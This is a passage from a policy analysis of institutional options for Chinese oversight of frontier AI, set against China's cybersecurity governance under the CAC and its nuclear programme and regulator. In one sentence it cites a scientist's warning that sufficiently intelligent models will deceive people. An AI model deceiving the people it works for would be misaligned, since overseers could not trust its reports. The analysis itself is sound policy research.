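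Giving the job to the Central National Security Commission would be the quickest option, since Xi could put AI on its agenda. But the CAC would still receive companies' filings and laboratories would still run the tests, with the commission deciding the few cases that nobody below it could settle. This could work for a single alarming model, but it would work badly if several companies released such models every month, because the commission's members are too busy to study each one.

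A new central AI commission would give AI a permanent place near the top of the Party. It would also overlap with the commissions for cyberspace and for science and technology, and the Party has used two rounds of reform to remove such overlaps. The new commission would not necessarily be a security body. If its office were in the science ministry, it would hear mostly about research, and its chair would probably have to promote AI as well as control it.

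A leading small group would be easier to set up. The location of its office would matter most, because the office writes the papers that members argue over. If the office were in the CAC, the group would look much like the existing regulators with a stronger chair; if it were in the NDRC, the group would probably lean towards growth. A security organ would run the daily work only if the office were in the state security ministry, the option with the least public support. Any chair other than Xi would also struggle to settle a dispute between Cai's agencies and Ding's.

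### Would security officials look for the right dangers?

Most of Chen's list concerns what foreigners and other enemies might do with AI. Only the passage on social governance is mainly about the faults of AI systems, and it covers bias, misuse of personal data and legal responsibility. His priorities were similar in an April 2026 article on national security as a whole in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) lists the six threats he named there, starting with foreign-backed subversion and ending with the technology contest between great powers. An official with these priorities might work hard to keep Chinese users away from American chatbots while seeing a powerful Chinese model mainly as an asset.

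Defenders of the view can answer that official texts put political security first by convention, and that the order is a poor guide to where the ministry sends its staff. They can also point to a December 2024 essay, summarised by Concordia AI, by the head of a national security research office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The essay covers deepfakes and the risk of falling behind other countries, but also recommends preventing misuse of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. So security specialists can look beyond subversion. However, the essay does not explicitly discuss loss of control, and it recommends oversight by many parties, which is quite different from control by the security organs.

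### The pull of growth

China's leaders also strongly want progress in AI. In January 2026 Xi told a meeting of senior officials at the Central Party School that AI was "epoch-making" and called for faster progress in homegrown technology, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported. Trivium China notes that balancing AI development against its security risks was also a prominent topic there. MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, says the leadership presents AI as a cure for problems from an ageing population to weak consumer spending. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, argues that the party-state now sees artificial general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". If he is right, a security body that held back the best Chinese models would work against one of the leadership's main goals.

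Others see more caution. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the tone of the new five-year plan on AI "remarkably subdued". People's Daily wrote on 1 December 2026 that security and controllability were increasingly an important precondition for developing AI well. But even Chen does not ask for a slowdown. In Cowhig's English translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". In his *Qiushi* article, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), he treats coordinating development and security as a basic principle of Party rule.

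The desire for growth is a stronger argument against control by the state security ministry than against control by a commission under Xi. Xi is responsible for both growth and security, and could restrict one model while pushing the rest of the industry forward. He could also decide that beating the United States matters more than a worrying test result, and nobody below him could overrule that decision.

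### Secrecy and the scientists

Many of the people who best understand the extreme risks work openly and have close ties abroad. CnAISDA's leading figures include Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. A security body might refuse such people clearance because of their foreign contacts, or give them test results without the details needed to judge those results. Developers also couldn't build models to meet standards they weren't allowed to read.

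Scientists do reach the leadership, however. Zheng Nanning, an AI researcher at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo at its April 2025 session and offered policy advice. Zeng argued for putting safety first in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, published in English as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026). The American arrangement for testing Anthropic's models for nuclear dangers also shows that a government can give specialists clearance and let them work in secret. But a lecture or an interview gives leaders only a general sense of the danger. To decide about a particular model, they would need scientists who had seen the test data and could tell a minister that the ministry's own testers were wrong.

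Secrecy would also hinder the incident channel that China and the United States agreed on in September. Chen's ministry exists partly to keep American intelligence from learning about Chinese technology. If the ministry controlled information about an accident in a Chinese laboratory, its officers would have to tell Washington about the kind of weakness they normally work to hide.

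## Cybersecurity: does political rank make ministries comply?

A Party body in charge of frontier AI would depend on its chair's rank to settle disputes between agencies. Cybersecurity is the best test of whether rank makes ministries comply, because Xi Jinping took over its coordinating group in 2014. Until then, groups under the State Council had tried to coordinate the ministries that shared the field. Comparing the two periods is an imperfect test, because the Party changed the chair and the staff at about the same time and new laws followed within three years. Any of these changes could explain an improvement.

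### Twenty years of State Council groups

More than 20 agencies have helped govern China's internet since the country went online in 1994, including the State Tobacco Monopoly Bureau (Smith and Logan, 2018). The State Council tried to coordinate these agencies through groups for "informatisation", the official term for spreading computers and networks through government and the economy. Vice-premiers led the groups from 1993, Premier Zhu Rongji took over in 2001, and his successor Wen Jiabao followed in 2003 (Zhao, 2004).

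The 1999 group had a senior chair but few resources. DigiChina's *State Council General Office Notice Concerning Establishing a Leading Group* (1999) names Vice-Premier Wu Bangguo as chair. Most members were deputy heads of their agencies, which included the police and state security ministries, the Party's propaganda department and the army's General Staff. The group had no separate office or extra staff. The Ministry of Information Industry did its work, although the ministry was also one of the agencies the group was meant to coordinate.

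Things improved when the premier became chair in 2001 and the State Council set up an informatisation office. A smaller group for network and information security followed in 2002 or 2003 (accounts differ). In 2003 the leadership issued the country's first national policy on the subject, usually called Document 27 and translated by DigiChina as *Opinions Concerning Strengthening Information Security Protection Work* (2003). It covered the protection of critical infrastructure, encryption, monitoring and funding.

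Much of this stalled after 2008. At a workshop summarised by Lindsay (2012) in *China and Cybersecurity*, Jimmy Goodrich, who then worked for an American technology trade association, said the informatisation office had apparently closed during that year's government reorganisation, and the security group had closed too. The leadership re-formed the security group in 2009, but Goodrich found no public record of any meeting after that. By 2012, he said, many policies were in "deadlock" because senior leaders were busy with other matters and the agencies were defending their jurisdictions.

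Product certification was one of the worst cases. The police, the military, the secrecy bureau and other security bodies each ran their own schemes for testing the security of computer products. From 2004 to 2008 the national certification agency tried to combine these schemes, but met opposition in China and abroad. Some companies responded by skipping security testing. In 2014, Gierow found in *Cyber Security in China* that ministries still had separate standards. Companies had to complete a complicated certification for each ministry they wanted to sell to, and many small firms did not bother.

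The security group had plenty of political rank by 2012, so the deadlock seems to have had other causes. Its chair was Li Keqiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, and his deputies included the police minister, the head of propaganda and the army's chief of staff. According to The National Interest's *Will China and America Clash in Cyberspace?*, the group had its headquarters in the industry ministry, one of the rival agencies. It seems to have lacked a neutral staff and a chair with time for it. The State Council still issued a new policy on information security in 2012, but agencies mostly carried on with their own projects.

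### Xi's group and its office

Xi's Central Leading Group for Cybersecurity and Informatisation announced its first meeting on 27 February 2014. Its deputy chairs were Li Keqiang, the premier, and Liu Yunshan, the Standing Committee member responsible for propaganda. The other members included the governor of the central bank and the army's chief of staff. Segal, in *China’s New Small Leading Group on Cybersecurity and Internet Management*, counted at least six agencies with a say in cybersecurity policy and expected the new group to be able to resolve stand-offs between them.

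The group's office was the CAC, which began as a much smaller body. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to May 2011, when the State Council set up an internet office inside its own information office to manage online content and coordinate the agencies that policed it. In 2014 the leadership merged this office with the staff of Xi's group, and that August the State Council gave it authority over online content nationwide. Since then the CAC has been one institution with two names, one as a government regulator and one as a Party office.

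This double identity gives the CAC unusual access to top leaders. In an interview for Kuo's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), Leiden University scholar Rogier Creemers says that its place under the Central Committee gives it more political weight than an ordinary ministry. But the CAC holds only ministerial rank (Asia Society, *Decoding Chinese Politics*). In a dispute with the Ministry of Public Security (the police ministry), its director therefore has to persuade the ministry or ask the chair to step in.

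At first, the group met irregularly and the CAC was short of staff and money. DigiChina's *China’s Cyberspace Authorities Set to Gain Clout in Reorganization* also describes intense rivalries between the CAC and the police and industry ministries. The Party's 2018 reform, which turned the group into the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, also moved a technical centre from the industry ministry to the CAC. The centre is closely tied to CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, and develops tools for China's internet censorship system. A ministry rarely gives up such a body willingly, so the transfer is good evidence that the leadership could overrule a ministry when it chose to.

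It is less clear how often the commission itself intervened. DigiChina found no reports of commission meetings in the four years after the upgrade. The commission may have met in secret, and its leaders may have settled matters by circulating papers privately.

### A law that divided the work

The first major result was the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress adopted on 7 November 2016 and which took effect on 1 June 2017. The law puts the CAC in charge of overall planning and coordination, while the industry ministry, the police and other departments supervise security within their existing duties. This division of duties helped the law pass but postponed the hardest questions. DigiChina's late-2017 guide to the law notes that its drafters kept the principles broad to accommodate competing regulators.

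The most contested subject was critical information infrastructure, which covers the networks behind services such as energy, finance and transport. The police already set security requirements through their graded protection system. The new law created a second set of duties for critical infrastructure and gave the CAC a role in that system, but did not make clear how the two systems fitted together.

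Interim rules of May 2017 also gave the CAC a new tool, the cybersecurity review, which let it examine network products and services before critical infrastructure operators used them. At first the review office borrowed its staff from other agencies and informally examined a small number of foreign products. In April 2020, the CAC and eleven other agencies issued fuller rules. The eleven included the police and industry ministries, the NDRC, the Ministry of State Security and the central bank.

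Under the 2020 rules, an infrastructure operator had to assess whether a purchase might affect national security and apply for a review if it might. The review office, inside the CAC, studied the case and sent a draft conclusion to the other agencies. If they all agreed, the conclusion stood. If any objected, the case went into a special review, and the office needed approval from the Party's cyberspace commission to issue a result. Ordinary cases were supposed to take up to 45 working days and contested ones about three and a half months.

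This is a rare published example of how a dispute between Chinese agencies reaches a Party body. Each agency can force a closer review, but none can block a decision indefinitely, because the commission has final authority. Outsiders cannot tell how often agencies have objected, since the CAC does not publish the records.

### Two days to report a flaw

The authorities also wanted to learn quickly about software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers use to break into computers. In August 2017 the industry ministry issued measures for collecting information about threats and had CNCERT build a platform for it. In July 2021 the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry jointly required companies that make network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, starting on 1 September 2021. The ministry's platform passes the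 reports on to CNCERT and to a notification centre run by the police.

The same rules restrict what anyone may publish about a flaw before the maker has fixed it, and forbid giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the maker. The government therefore learns about some flaws while they can still be exploited. That helps it protect Chinese networks, but it could also help Chinese intelligence break into foreign ones.

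The first well-known test involved Alibaba Cloud. In November 2021 one of its engineers found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry heard about the flaw from someone else about two weeks later. According to Chinese press reports, it then suspended the company from its information-sharing partnership for six months. The ministry could act quickly because the rules clearly put it in charge of the reporting system. The CAC had helped write those rules, but the ministry received the reports and imposed the penalty.

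### The DiDi case

The CAC's most famous use of its powers was against DiDi, China's largest ride-hailing company. DiDi raised 4.4 billion US dollars by selling shares in New York on 30 June 2021. DigiChina notes that the CAC may already have asked DiDi to wait until the authorities had reviewed its cybersecurity. Two days after the sale, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the company, the first such review it had publicly announced.

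| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2021 | The review opens, and DiDi has to stop registering new users | Cybersecurity Review Office, inside the CAC |
| 4 July 2021 | App stores receive an order to remove DiDi's main app | CAC |
| 10 July 2021 | A draft rule extends reviews to share listings abroad | CAC |
| 16 July 2021 | Inspectors enter the company | CAC with the police, state security, natural resources and transport ministries, the tax administration and the market regulator |
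| 15 February 2022 | The revised review rules take effect | CAC and twelve other agencies |
| June 2022 | DiDi leaves the New York Stock Exchange | DiDi |
| 21 July 2022 | DiDi receives a fine of 8.026 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion US dollars | CAC |
| January 2023 | DiDi starts registering new users again | DiDi, with the review office's consent |

The legal basis for the DiDi review was weak at the start. The review office cited the National Security Law, the Cybersecurity Law and the 2020 review rules, but the 2020 rules covered purchases of equipment and services by infrastructure operators, and DiDi had sold shares. Eight days into the review, the CAC published a draft rule that would fill the gap by requiring a review before a company with personal data on more than one million users could list abroad. DigiChina doubts that the CAC had clear authority at the time to review the listing,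 halt new registrations or remove the apps, though its actions matched recent Party policy on data leaving the country.

The review also lasted more than a year, although the rules in force when it began allowed about three and a half months for a contested case, and the revised rules allowed five. The CAC published a short statement and some answers to journalists, but it withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DigiChina concludes that politics may have mattered more than data security. That is plausible, although the company had recorded millions of people's journeys, and any government might worry about such data.

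The fine had a firmer legal basis, because by then the CAC had two more laws. According to Teneo's *China Cybersecurity and Data Regulation* (2021), the Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law on 1 November, both after the review had started. The CAC avoided the charge of applying them retroactively by describing the violations as continuous since June 2015. It listed sixteen kinds of violation, including the excessive collection of passengers' data, and cited the two new laws along with the Cybersecurity Law. The Personal Information Protection Law probably accounts for most of the fine, since it allows penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's annual revenue. The CAC also fined DiDi's chairman and its president one million yuan each.

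The CAC had also opened reviews of two other companies that had recently listed in New York, a freight platform and a recruitment site. DigiChina found no official announcement of how the reviews ended. The companies said only that they had corrected unspecified security problems.

The DiDi case shows that the CAC could gather several powerful agencies around a single company and force it to change course, but not that the CAC could make those agencies do something they disliked. The police and the state security ministry had their own reasons to worry about maps and travel records, and none of the agencies that visited DiDi had to give up any powers. DigiChina also points out that outsiders do not know how the review office worked with the other agencies.

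### What the ministries kept

The harder test is whether the police and industry ministries yielded when their own powers were at stake. Between August and October 2017, inspectors from the national legislature visited six provinces to check how the law was being implemented. They reported that the "nine dragons" of rival authorities still ruled the field and that the CAC was meeting resistance as coordinator (DigiChina, *Report Concerning the Inspection of the Implementation of the “Cybersecurity Law”*, 2017). Companies complained that several agencies inspected the same systems and applied different standards. These were serious criticisms, but the law was less than three months old when the inspection began.

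The problem persisted in September 2020, when the police ministry issued guidance that joined its own graded protection system to the protection of critical infrastructure. Other departments would identify the critical networks in their sectors and report them to the police ministry, which would draw up the overall plan. The commentary in DigiChina's *Translation: Chinese Government Clarifies Cybersecurity Authorities* (2020) notes that the guidance rarely mentions the CAC and concludes that the police had gained significant ground. The CAC remained responsible for security reviews of what infrastructure operators buy.

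The State Council largely confirmed this arrangement in a regulation that took effect in September 2021. The police ministry guides and supervises the protection of critical infrastructure, under the CAC's overall coordination. In practice, an infrastructure operator has to satisfy the police, its own sector's regulator and, for sensitive purchases, the CAC.

| Task | Before 2014 | By the mid-2020s |
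|---|---|---|
| Online content | Many agencies, with an internet office under the State Council from 2011 | CAC |
| Critical infrastructure | Police ministry and sector regulators | Police ministry supervises, CAC coordinates |
| Security of products | Separate certification schemes | Joint reviews run by the CAC, alongside other certification |
| Reports of software flaws | Partly CNCERT, under the industry ministry | Industry ministry, which shares them with CNCERT and the police |
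| Personal data | No single law or regulator | CAC coordinates, with several other regulators |

Creemers told Kuo that years of conflict between the CAC and the police ministry meant that few data protection regulations appeared. The two data laws of 2021 were partly an attempt to settle who was responsible for what. In *China's Cybersecurity Regime*, Creemers (2022) finds considerable progress in carrying out the Cybersecurity Law but also unevenness, which he blames on "bureaucratic tussles" and the difficulty of adding security to systems already in use. That difficulty would have caused some delay even if the ministries had fully complied.

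Local governments were another source of conflict. In July 2018 Facebook gained permission to open a company in China and lost it almost immediately. Smith and Logan think a dispute between provincial bodies and the CAC caused the reversal. Xi's position at the top of the system evidently did not stop local officials from approving something his own office, the CAC, opposed.

The police, the industry ministry and the market regulator each still hold enforcement powers over cybersecurity, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers. The duplicate inspections and delayed rules are better evidence of failed coordination than this division of powers, because the Cybersecurity Law was meant to leave the ministries with real duties.

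Rank seems to have worked better on companies than on ministries. DiDi had nobody to appeal to once the CAC had the leadership's backing. The police ministry has its own experts, officers in every county and leaders with access to the top, so the CAC could not simply take over its work. Xi may instead have been happy for the police to supervise critical infrastructure, in which case the ministry was following his wishes and the CAC had to give way. This is hard to rule out, but it does not explain why he would have wanted the data rules delayed for years.

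### A new chair and a new data agency

In 2023 Xi appears to have handed the commission to Cai Qi, his chief of staff. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping's chief of staff is China's new internet tsar, sources say* reported that Cai had taken charge in the first half of that year, without any official announcement. Trivium China's *Cai Qi rules China's cyberspace* (2024) dates that report to late March 2024. Creemers, a specialist, still described the commission as chaired by Xi in November 2023.

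Cai outranks every minister and works closely with Xi, so he can probably settle most disputes between civilian agencies. He probably cannot settle those that involve the army, whose chief of staff was a member of the original group. No public evidence shows whether ministries have become more or less cooperative since the handover.

The CAC also lost some of its responsibilities in 2023, when the new National Data Administration under the NDRC took over planning for a "digital China", the coordination of smart cities, and the sharing and use of important public data. The CAC kept data security, the protection of personal information and control over data leaving the country. Sheehan explains that the CAC had concentrated on regulating data, while the new agency was supposed to promote its use in the economy.

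The reorganisation weakens the idea that an agency's powers are safe once it has a top leader above it. Xi led the Party that adopted the plan, and a leadership worried about growth had good reason to take the promotion of data away from a regulator known for restricting it. The reported change of chair came at about the same time, but the timing alone doesn't show that the CAC lost powers because Xi was no longer above it.

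Sheehan suggests that the appointment of Liu Liehong as the first head of the data agency may have been a political compromise, because he came from the CAC. The evidence for this is thin. Liu had been a deputy director of the CAC, but he had since served as a vice-minister of industry and as chairman of China Unicom, a state telecommunications company. His experience would have made him an obvious candidate even if the agencies had not been bargaining over the post.

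### Did content control crowd out technical security?

Criticism that the CAC puts content ahead of technical security predates its AI rules. In *Information control 2.0*, Alsabah (2016) found that the CAC's job advertisements mainly sought people with at least two years' experience in propaganda. Most of the departments he could identify dealt with online news, comment and other content. The police ministry still handled cybercrime, and its minister, Guo Shengkun, represented China in cyber talks with the United States.

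The National Interest article makes the stronger claim that putting ideological security first "creates serious defensive gaps" in China's networks. An episode from 2009, before the CAC existed, shows how controlling content can make computers less safe. The industry ministry ordered computer makers to install Green Dam, a program meant to block pornography, on every new machine sold in China. Gierow recounts that Chinese experts found flaws that would have let hackers spy on any computer with the program installed. Millions of computers would have been exposed, but the government backed down within months.

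The choice of leaders also supports the criticism. The CAC's first two directors, Lu Wei and Xu Lin, both came from propaganda work. In 2018 DigiChina suggested that a more technical successor would signal greater attention to security. The next director, Zhuang Rongwen, had an engineering background, but he was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. One of the South China Morning Post's sources called Cai Qi the "natural choice" to chair the commission because most of its work involved spreading the Party's messages online.

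One reply is that Chinese leaders define the problem differently. Cai Cuihong (2015), a Chinese scholar of international relations, writes that cybersecurity in China is a matter of social governance as well as technical protection. On this definition, controlling rumours is part of the CAC's security work, not a distraction from it. That explains the CAC's priorities, but it does not answer the practical complaint, because officials who spend their time removing posts have less time to protect networks such as a power company's.

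The CAC was never supposed to do all the technical work alone. The legislature's inspectors reported that the CAC and other departments had checked 11,000 important systems in 2016 and made more than 4,000 suggestions for improving them. Operators had registered 140,000 systems under the police ministry's graded protection scheme, and inspections under that scheme had found and fixed nearly 400,000 flaws in recent years. The CAC also supervises TC260, which writes security standards, and in 2018 it gained the technical centre, though the centre supports censorship as well as network defence.

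The inspectors also tested whether this work had made systems safe. They picked 120 important systems at random and had specialists attack them remotely without warning the operators. The specialists found vulnerabilities in 30 of them, a worrying share. The 30 included some of the provincial platforms that supervised the internet, where an intruder could have uploaded, downloaded or deleted files. The inspectors had no similar test from before 2014, so nobody can tell from these figures whether Chinese networks had become safer under Xi's group.

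## Nuclear technology: can one body both promote and police?

Half a century before Xi took charge of cybersecurity, China had a powerful body coordinating its effort to build an atomic bomb. On 3 November 1962 Mao Zedong approved a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to take over the atomic weapons programme. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its help, and the Second Ministry of Machine Building, which ran the nuclear industry, had proposed testing a first bomb in 1964. The Central Committee did not issue its formal decision on the commission until 14 December, after Zhou had already chaired two meetings. The second meeting gave the bomb priority over every other advanced weapon.

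### The commission of 1962

*Tackling crucial scientific and technical research tasks guaranteed by national system*, by the historian Chen Yue (2025), lists the commission's fifteen members as Zhou, seven vice-premiers and seven officials of ministerial rank. They included the leaders responsible for planning, finance and defence research, the ministers for metallurgy, chemicals and machinery, and Liu Jie, the minister who ran the nuclear industry. If Liu needed special steel, the official who controlled it sat on the same commission, as did Zhou, who as premier outranked them both.

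A small office did the commission's daily work from inside the National Defence Industry Office, whose head, Luo Ruiqing, had proposed the commission. According to *Practice, characteristics, and implications of national science and technology system* (Jiang Xiaosheng, 2025), the founding decision called the commission an organ of administrative power. Unlike most of the groups described earlier, which could only coordinate, the commission could move people, materials and money wherever the programme needed them.

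For example, in January 1963 the Second Ministry reported urgent problems at its uranium mines, and in March the commission responded with eight decisions addressing them. In all, 26 ministries and other central departments, 20 provinces and more than 900 factories, institutes and universities worked on the bomb.

The leadership was commandeering people and supplies before the commission existed. The CCP Central Committee (1961) reserved resources for the nuclear programme and ordered that all the Second Ministry's supplies travel as military freight, for secrecy and speed. In 1960 Nie Rongzhen, the vice-premier in charge of defence science, told the physicist Qian Sanqiang to pick the people who would prepare the test site. *Pick up Generals and Deploy Soldiers & Major Breakthrough* (Jia, Ying and Liu, 2022) quotes Qian recalling that, under this order, no institute could haggle over anyone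 he named.

The weapons drive displaced other nuclear work. Chen Yue finds that research on nuclear power stations, medicine and farming stalled or shrank as soon as the drive began in earnest. The leadership also put off the nuclear submarine and suspended construction of the plutonium production line so that all resources could go into enriched uranium.

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and tested a hydrogen bomb 32 months later, a shorter gap than for any of the four earlier nuclear powers. It is hard to judge how much of this the commission achieved. China had decided in January 1955 to build a nuclear industry, and a three-man leading group had overseen the field since July of that year. The Soviet Union had supplied a research reactor and training. Zhou's commission took over for the last two years before the atomic test, when the main task was to clear bottlenecks,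 which a body of vice-premiers is well suited to do.

The Chinese histories also tend to celebrate the programme. Jiang, a former Party official at a uranium plant, writes that hardly anyone bargained over orders in those days. That seems doubtful, because the programme needed a premier and seven vice-premiers to get what it wanted from the ministries. In *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, Cheung (2025) writes more convincingly that the mobilisation had to contend with a deeply fragmented bureaucracy, and was easy for leaders to justify because the country was on a war footing.

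### What the commission did about safety

According to the programme's records, the builders mostly had to handle safety themselves. The 1960 planning for the test site included radiation protection, and an institute set up in 1963 to run the tests was also responsible for their safety. The commission's list of tasks covers industry, research, testing, cooperation and the movement of resources, but includes no separate duty to protect workers or the public. None of the commission's members came from the health ministry, although a committee of scientists and officials that the Academy of Sciences had set up for nuclear research in 1958 included a vice-minister of health.

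Letters from the last weeks before the test give some idea of what worried the leaders. The commission met on 16 and 17 September 1964 to discuss when to test. Zhou then offered Mao three options in *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion* (1964). China could test that autumn, wait until the following April or May and test an air-dropped bomb as well, or delay for strategic reasons until new bases and missile production were ready. So the commission was willing to consider a delay, but the reasons it gave were military and practical.

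Everything was ready for the test by October. In his *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), Zhou let the commanders at the site choose a day between 15 and 20 October according to the weather, which affected fallout as well as the success of the test. The other precautions in the letter were air defence, secrecy, and the removal of documents and equipment from places an enemy might bomb. A book extract in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, adds that only eight people were supposed to know the timing and that the bomb was code-named "Miss Qiu".

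Zhou had a reputation for caution, and he told the programme's staff to be meticulous and leave nothing to chance. This often served both safety and the programme's success, since a bomb that goes off too early is both dangerous and a failure. But the two aims can conflict. In October 1966 China successfully fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across several hundred kilometres of its own territory. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* traces the approval to a meeting that Zhou chaired that March, after the technical institutes had reported on whether the test could succeed. The institutes that judged the risk were also building the weapon, and the account mentions no outside body with the power to object. China also carried out about half of its 45 nuclear tests in the open air, the last of these in 1980.

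Much of this is still secret, so there may have been arguments about safety that historians have not seen. The later division of powers is clearer. After the hydrogen bomb, Zhou handed the power of approval down to the Second Ministry, which built the nuclear facilities and so was now approving its own work. The commission turned mainly to missiles and satellites. It lasted for years, and its members were still discussing priorities for nuclear weapons in 1978 and 1979, according to NDU Press (2015), the publisher of the US National Defense University.

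### A regulator of its own

The change came when China decided to build nuclear power stations near large cities. In October 1984 the State Council set up the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) under the State Science and Technology Commission, outside the ministry that ran the nuclear industry. Its first director, Jiang Shengjie, had helped run the plants that made material for the bomb. Choosing someone from the industry was almost unavoidable, since nobody else in China knew the technology.

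In October 1986, six months after the Chernobyl disaster, the State Council gave the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA) the job of licensing civilian nuclear facilities and the right to supervise their safety independently. China's first nuclear power station, at Qinshan on the coast south of Shanghai, did not supply electricity until December 1991, so the regulator had five years with these powers to write rules and train inspectors before it had a working power reactor to inspect.

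The United States had taken much longer to separate the two roles. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power from 1946 until Congress split it up in 1974. Japan kept its main nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted the industry until after Fukushima.

China's nuclear regulator, the NNSA, was a separate body until 1998, when the State Council moved it into the environmental protection agency. That agency became a ministry in 2008 and is now the Ministry of Ecology and Environment. The NNSA is now a second name for the part of the ministry that handles nuclear safety, and a vice-minister heads it. The environment ministry doesn't sell reactors, so it is a better place for the regulator than the old nuclear ministry. But the arrangement also puts the regulator's head one grade below a minister. The head of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the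 state company that inherited most of the nuclear ministry's business, traditionally holds the same vice-ministerial grade.

| Task | Who does it | Where that body sits |
|---|---|---|
| Approve new nuclear power projects | State Council | The cabinet itself |
| Plan how much nuclear power to build | National Energy Administration | Under the NDRC |
| Develop the nuclear industry and represent China at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | China Atomic Energy Authority | In the defence-industry administration, under the industry ministry |
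| License and inspect civilian facilities | NNSA | Environment ministry |
| Coordinate the response to an accident | National Nuclear Accident Emergency Coordination Committee | Office with the China Atomic Energy Authority |

The emergency committee puts the army and the civilian ministries in one structure. It dates from the early 1990s, and a 1993 State Council regulation divided the work between the central government, the provinces and the plant operators. Under the 2013 national plan, the minister of industry chairs the committee. For the worst accidents, the State Council can set up a national command above it. The committee's office belongs to the side of the government that develops nuclear energy. This is practical because the nuclear industry has most of the specialist equipment and crews, but it means the public might depend on the industry's own ministry for information in the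 first hours of an accident. The regulator would still have its own monitors and its own inspectors at the plant.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the following days. China then had 13 working power reactors and more than two dozen under construction, the largest building programme in the world. On 12 March Zhang Lijun, a vice-minister at the Ministry of Environmental Protection, which housed the nuclear regulator, told reporters that China would not change its plans for nuclear power.

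Four days later the State Council overruled him. At a meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao, it stopped approving nuclear projects, including those already in preparation, until the government had a nuclear safety plan. It also ordered inspections of every nuclear facility and a review of the reactors under construction against the most advanced standards. The next day shoppers in many cities bought up the salt in stores, mistakenly believing its iodine would protect them from radiation, and the NDRC had to tell local officials to keep prices under control.

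| Date | What happened | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March 2011 | Approvals stop and inspections begin | State Council |
| March to December 2011 | Teams visit plants and other nuclear sites | NNSA, National Energy Administration and earthquake administration |
| 31 May 2012 | The cabinet hears the results and agrees to a safety plan in principle | State Council |
| June 2012 | Plants receive a common list of improvements | NNSA |
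| 24 October 2012 | The cabinet approves new plans for nuclear power, which ends the halt | State Council |
| Early 2015 | Two new reactors at Hongyanhe, in the north-east, win approval | State Council |

The inspectors spent more than nine months on 41 reactors operating or under construction, three awaiting construction, and civilian research reactors and fuel plants. They concluded that the power stations basically met Chinese rules and IAEA standards. But they also found that flood protection at Qinshan fell short of the newer requirements, some older research and fuel facilities had weak protection against earthquakes, and several plants had no proper procedures for a severe accident.

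The NNSA's list of improvements followed closely from what had failed in Japan. Plants had to block water from reaching important equipment, and Qinshan raised its sea wall. Plants also had to keep mobile pumps and generators ready, monitor the water in their spent fuel pools, deal with the explosive hydrogen that an overheated core can produce, and ensure that their emergency control centres would remain usable.

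The formal halt lasted 19 months. When it ended, the State Council said that new reactors must meet the safety standards of the latest generation, and that it would approve only a few projects by 2015, all on the coast. It set a target of 58 gigawatts of working capacity by 2020, where officials before the accident had talked of 70 or more. Three well-advanced inland projects, in Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi, remained on hold. Wangjiang county in Anhui, across the Yangtze from the Jiangxi site, had asked its provincial government to have that project stopped and complained that the developers had understated the number of people living nearby.

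The halt was a serious intervention, but a limited one. Working reactors kept running, and construction continued at most sites where it had already begun. The NNSA did not impose the halt, and it shared the inspections with the energy administration, which plans the expansion of nuclear power. The wait until 2015 had causes besides safety, including delays to the new American-designed reactors China had chosen and slower growth in electricity demand.

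Still, the pause in reactor approvals is the clearest case in which China's central leaders slowed a technology they wanted. They could act quickly because every new reactor needed the State Council's permission. They could use the pause well because the NNSA already had inspectors, standards and fairly good knowledge of each plant. Without such a regulator, the State Council would have had little idea what to require before resuming approvals.

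Approvals later rose well above their old pace. The State Council approved ten reactors in 2022, ten in 2023, eleven in 2024 and ten in 2025.

### Is the regulator independent enough?

In January 2011, two months before Fukushima, the State Council's own research office warned that the regulator, the NNSA, was too weak and that nuclear construction was outpacing safety supervision. It wanted the NNSA to become a separate body directly under the State Council. It said that most countries had 30 to 40 regulators for each reactor, while the NNSA had only about 1,000 people, a number that would have to more than quadruple by 2020.

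Staff counts vary widely. Some reports from 2011 give about 300, probably because they leave out technical support staff or posts the government had approved but not yet filled. By the mid-2010s the total was around 1,000, with fewer than 100 at headquarters, more than 300 in six regional offices and most of the rest at a technical centre that reviews designs.

A staff of a thousand would have been plenty for the 13 reactors China had in March 2011. By the spring of 2025 it had 58 working reactors, and the same staff would come to about 17 per reactor. The real ratio is lower, since many of those people supervise construction sites, fuel plants and the radioactive sources used in hospitals and industry. On the other hand, China builds several reactors to the same design, so one review can cover many of them.

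Foreign regulators noticed the shortage. In 2014 Philippe Jamet, a commissioner of France's nuclear safety authority, told the French parliament that his Chinese counterparts lacked resources and were "overwhelmed." His authority had been trying to exchange information with them about a French reactor design that both countries were building.

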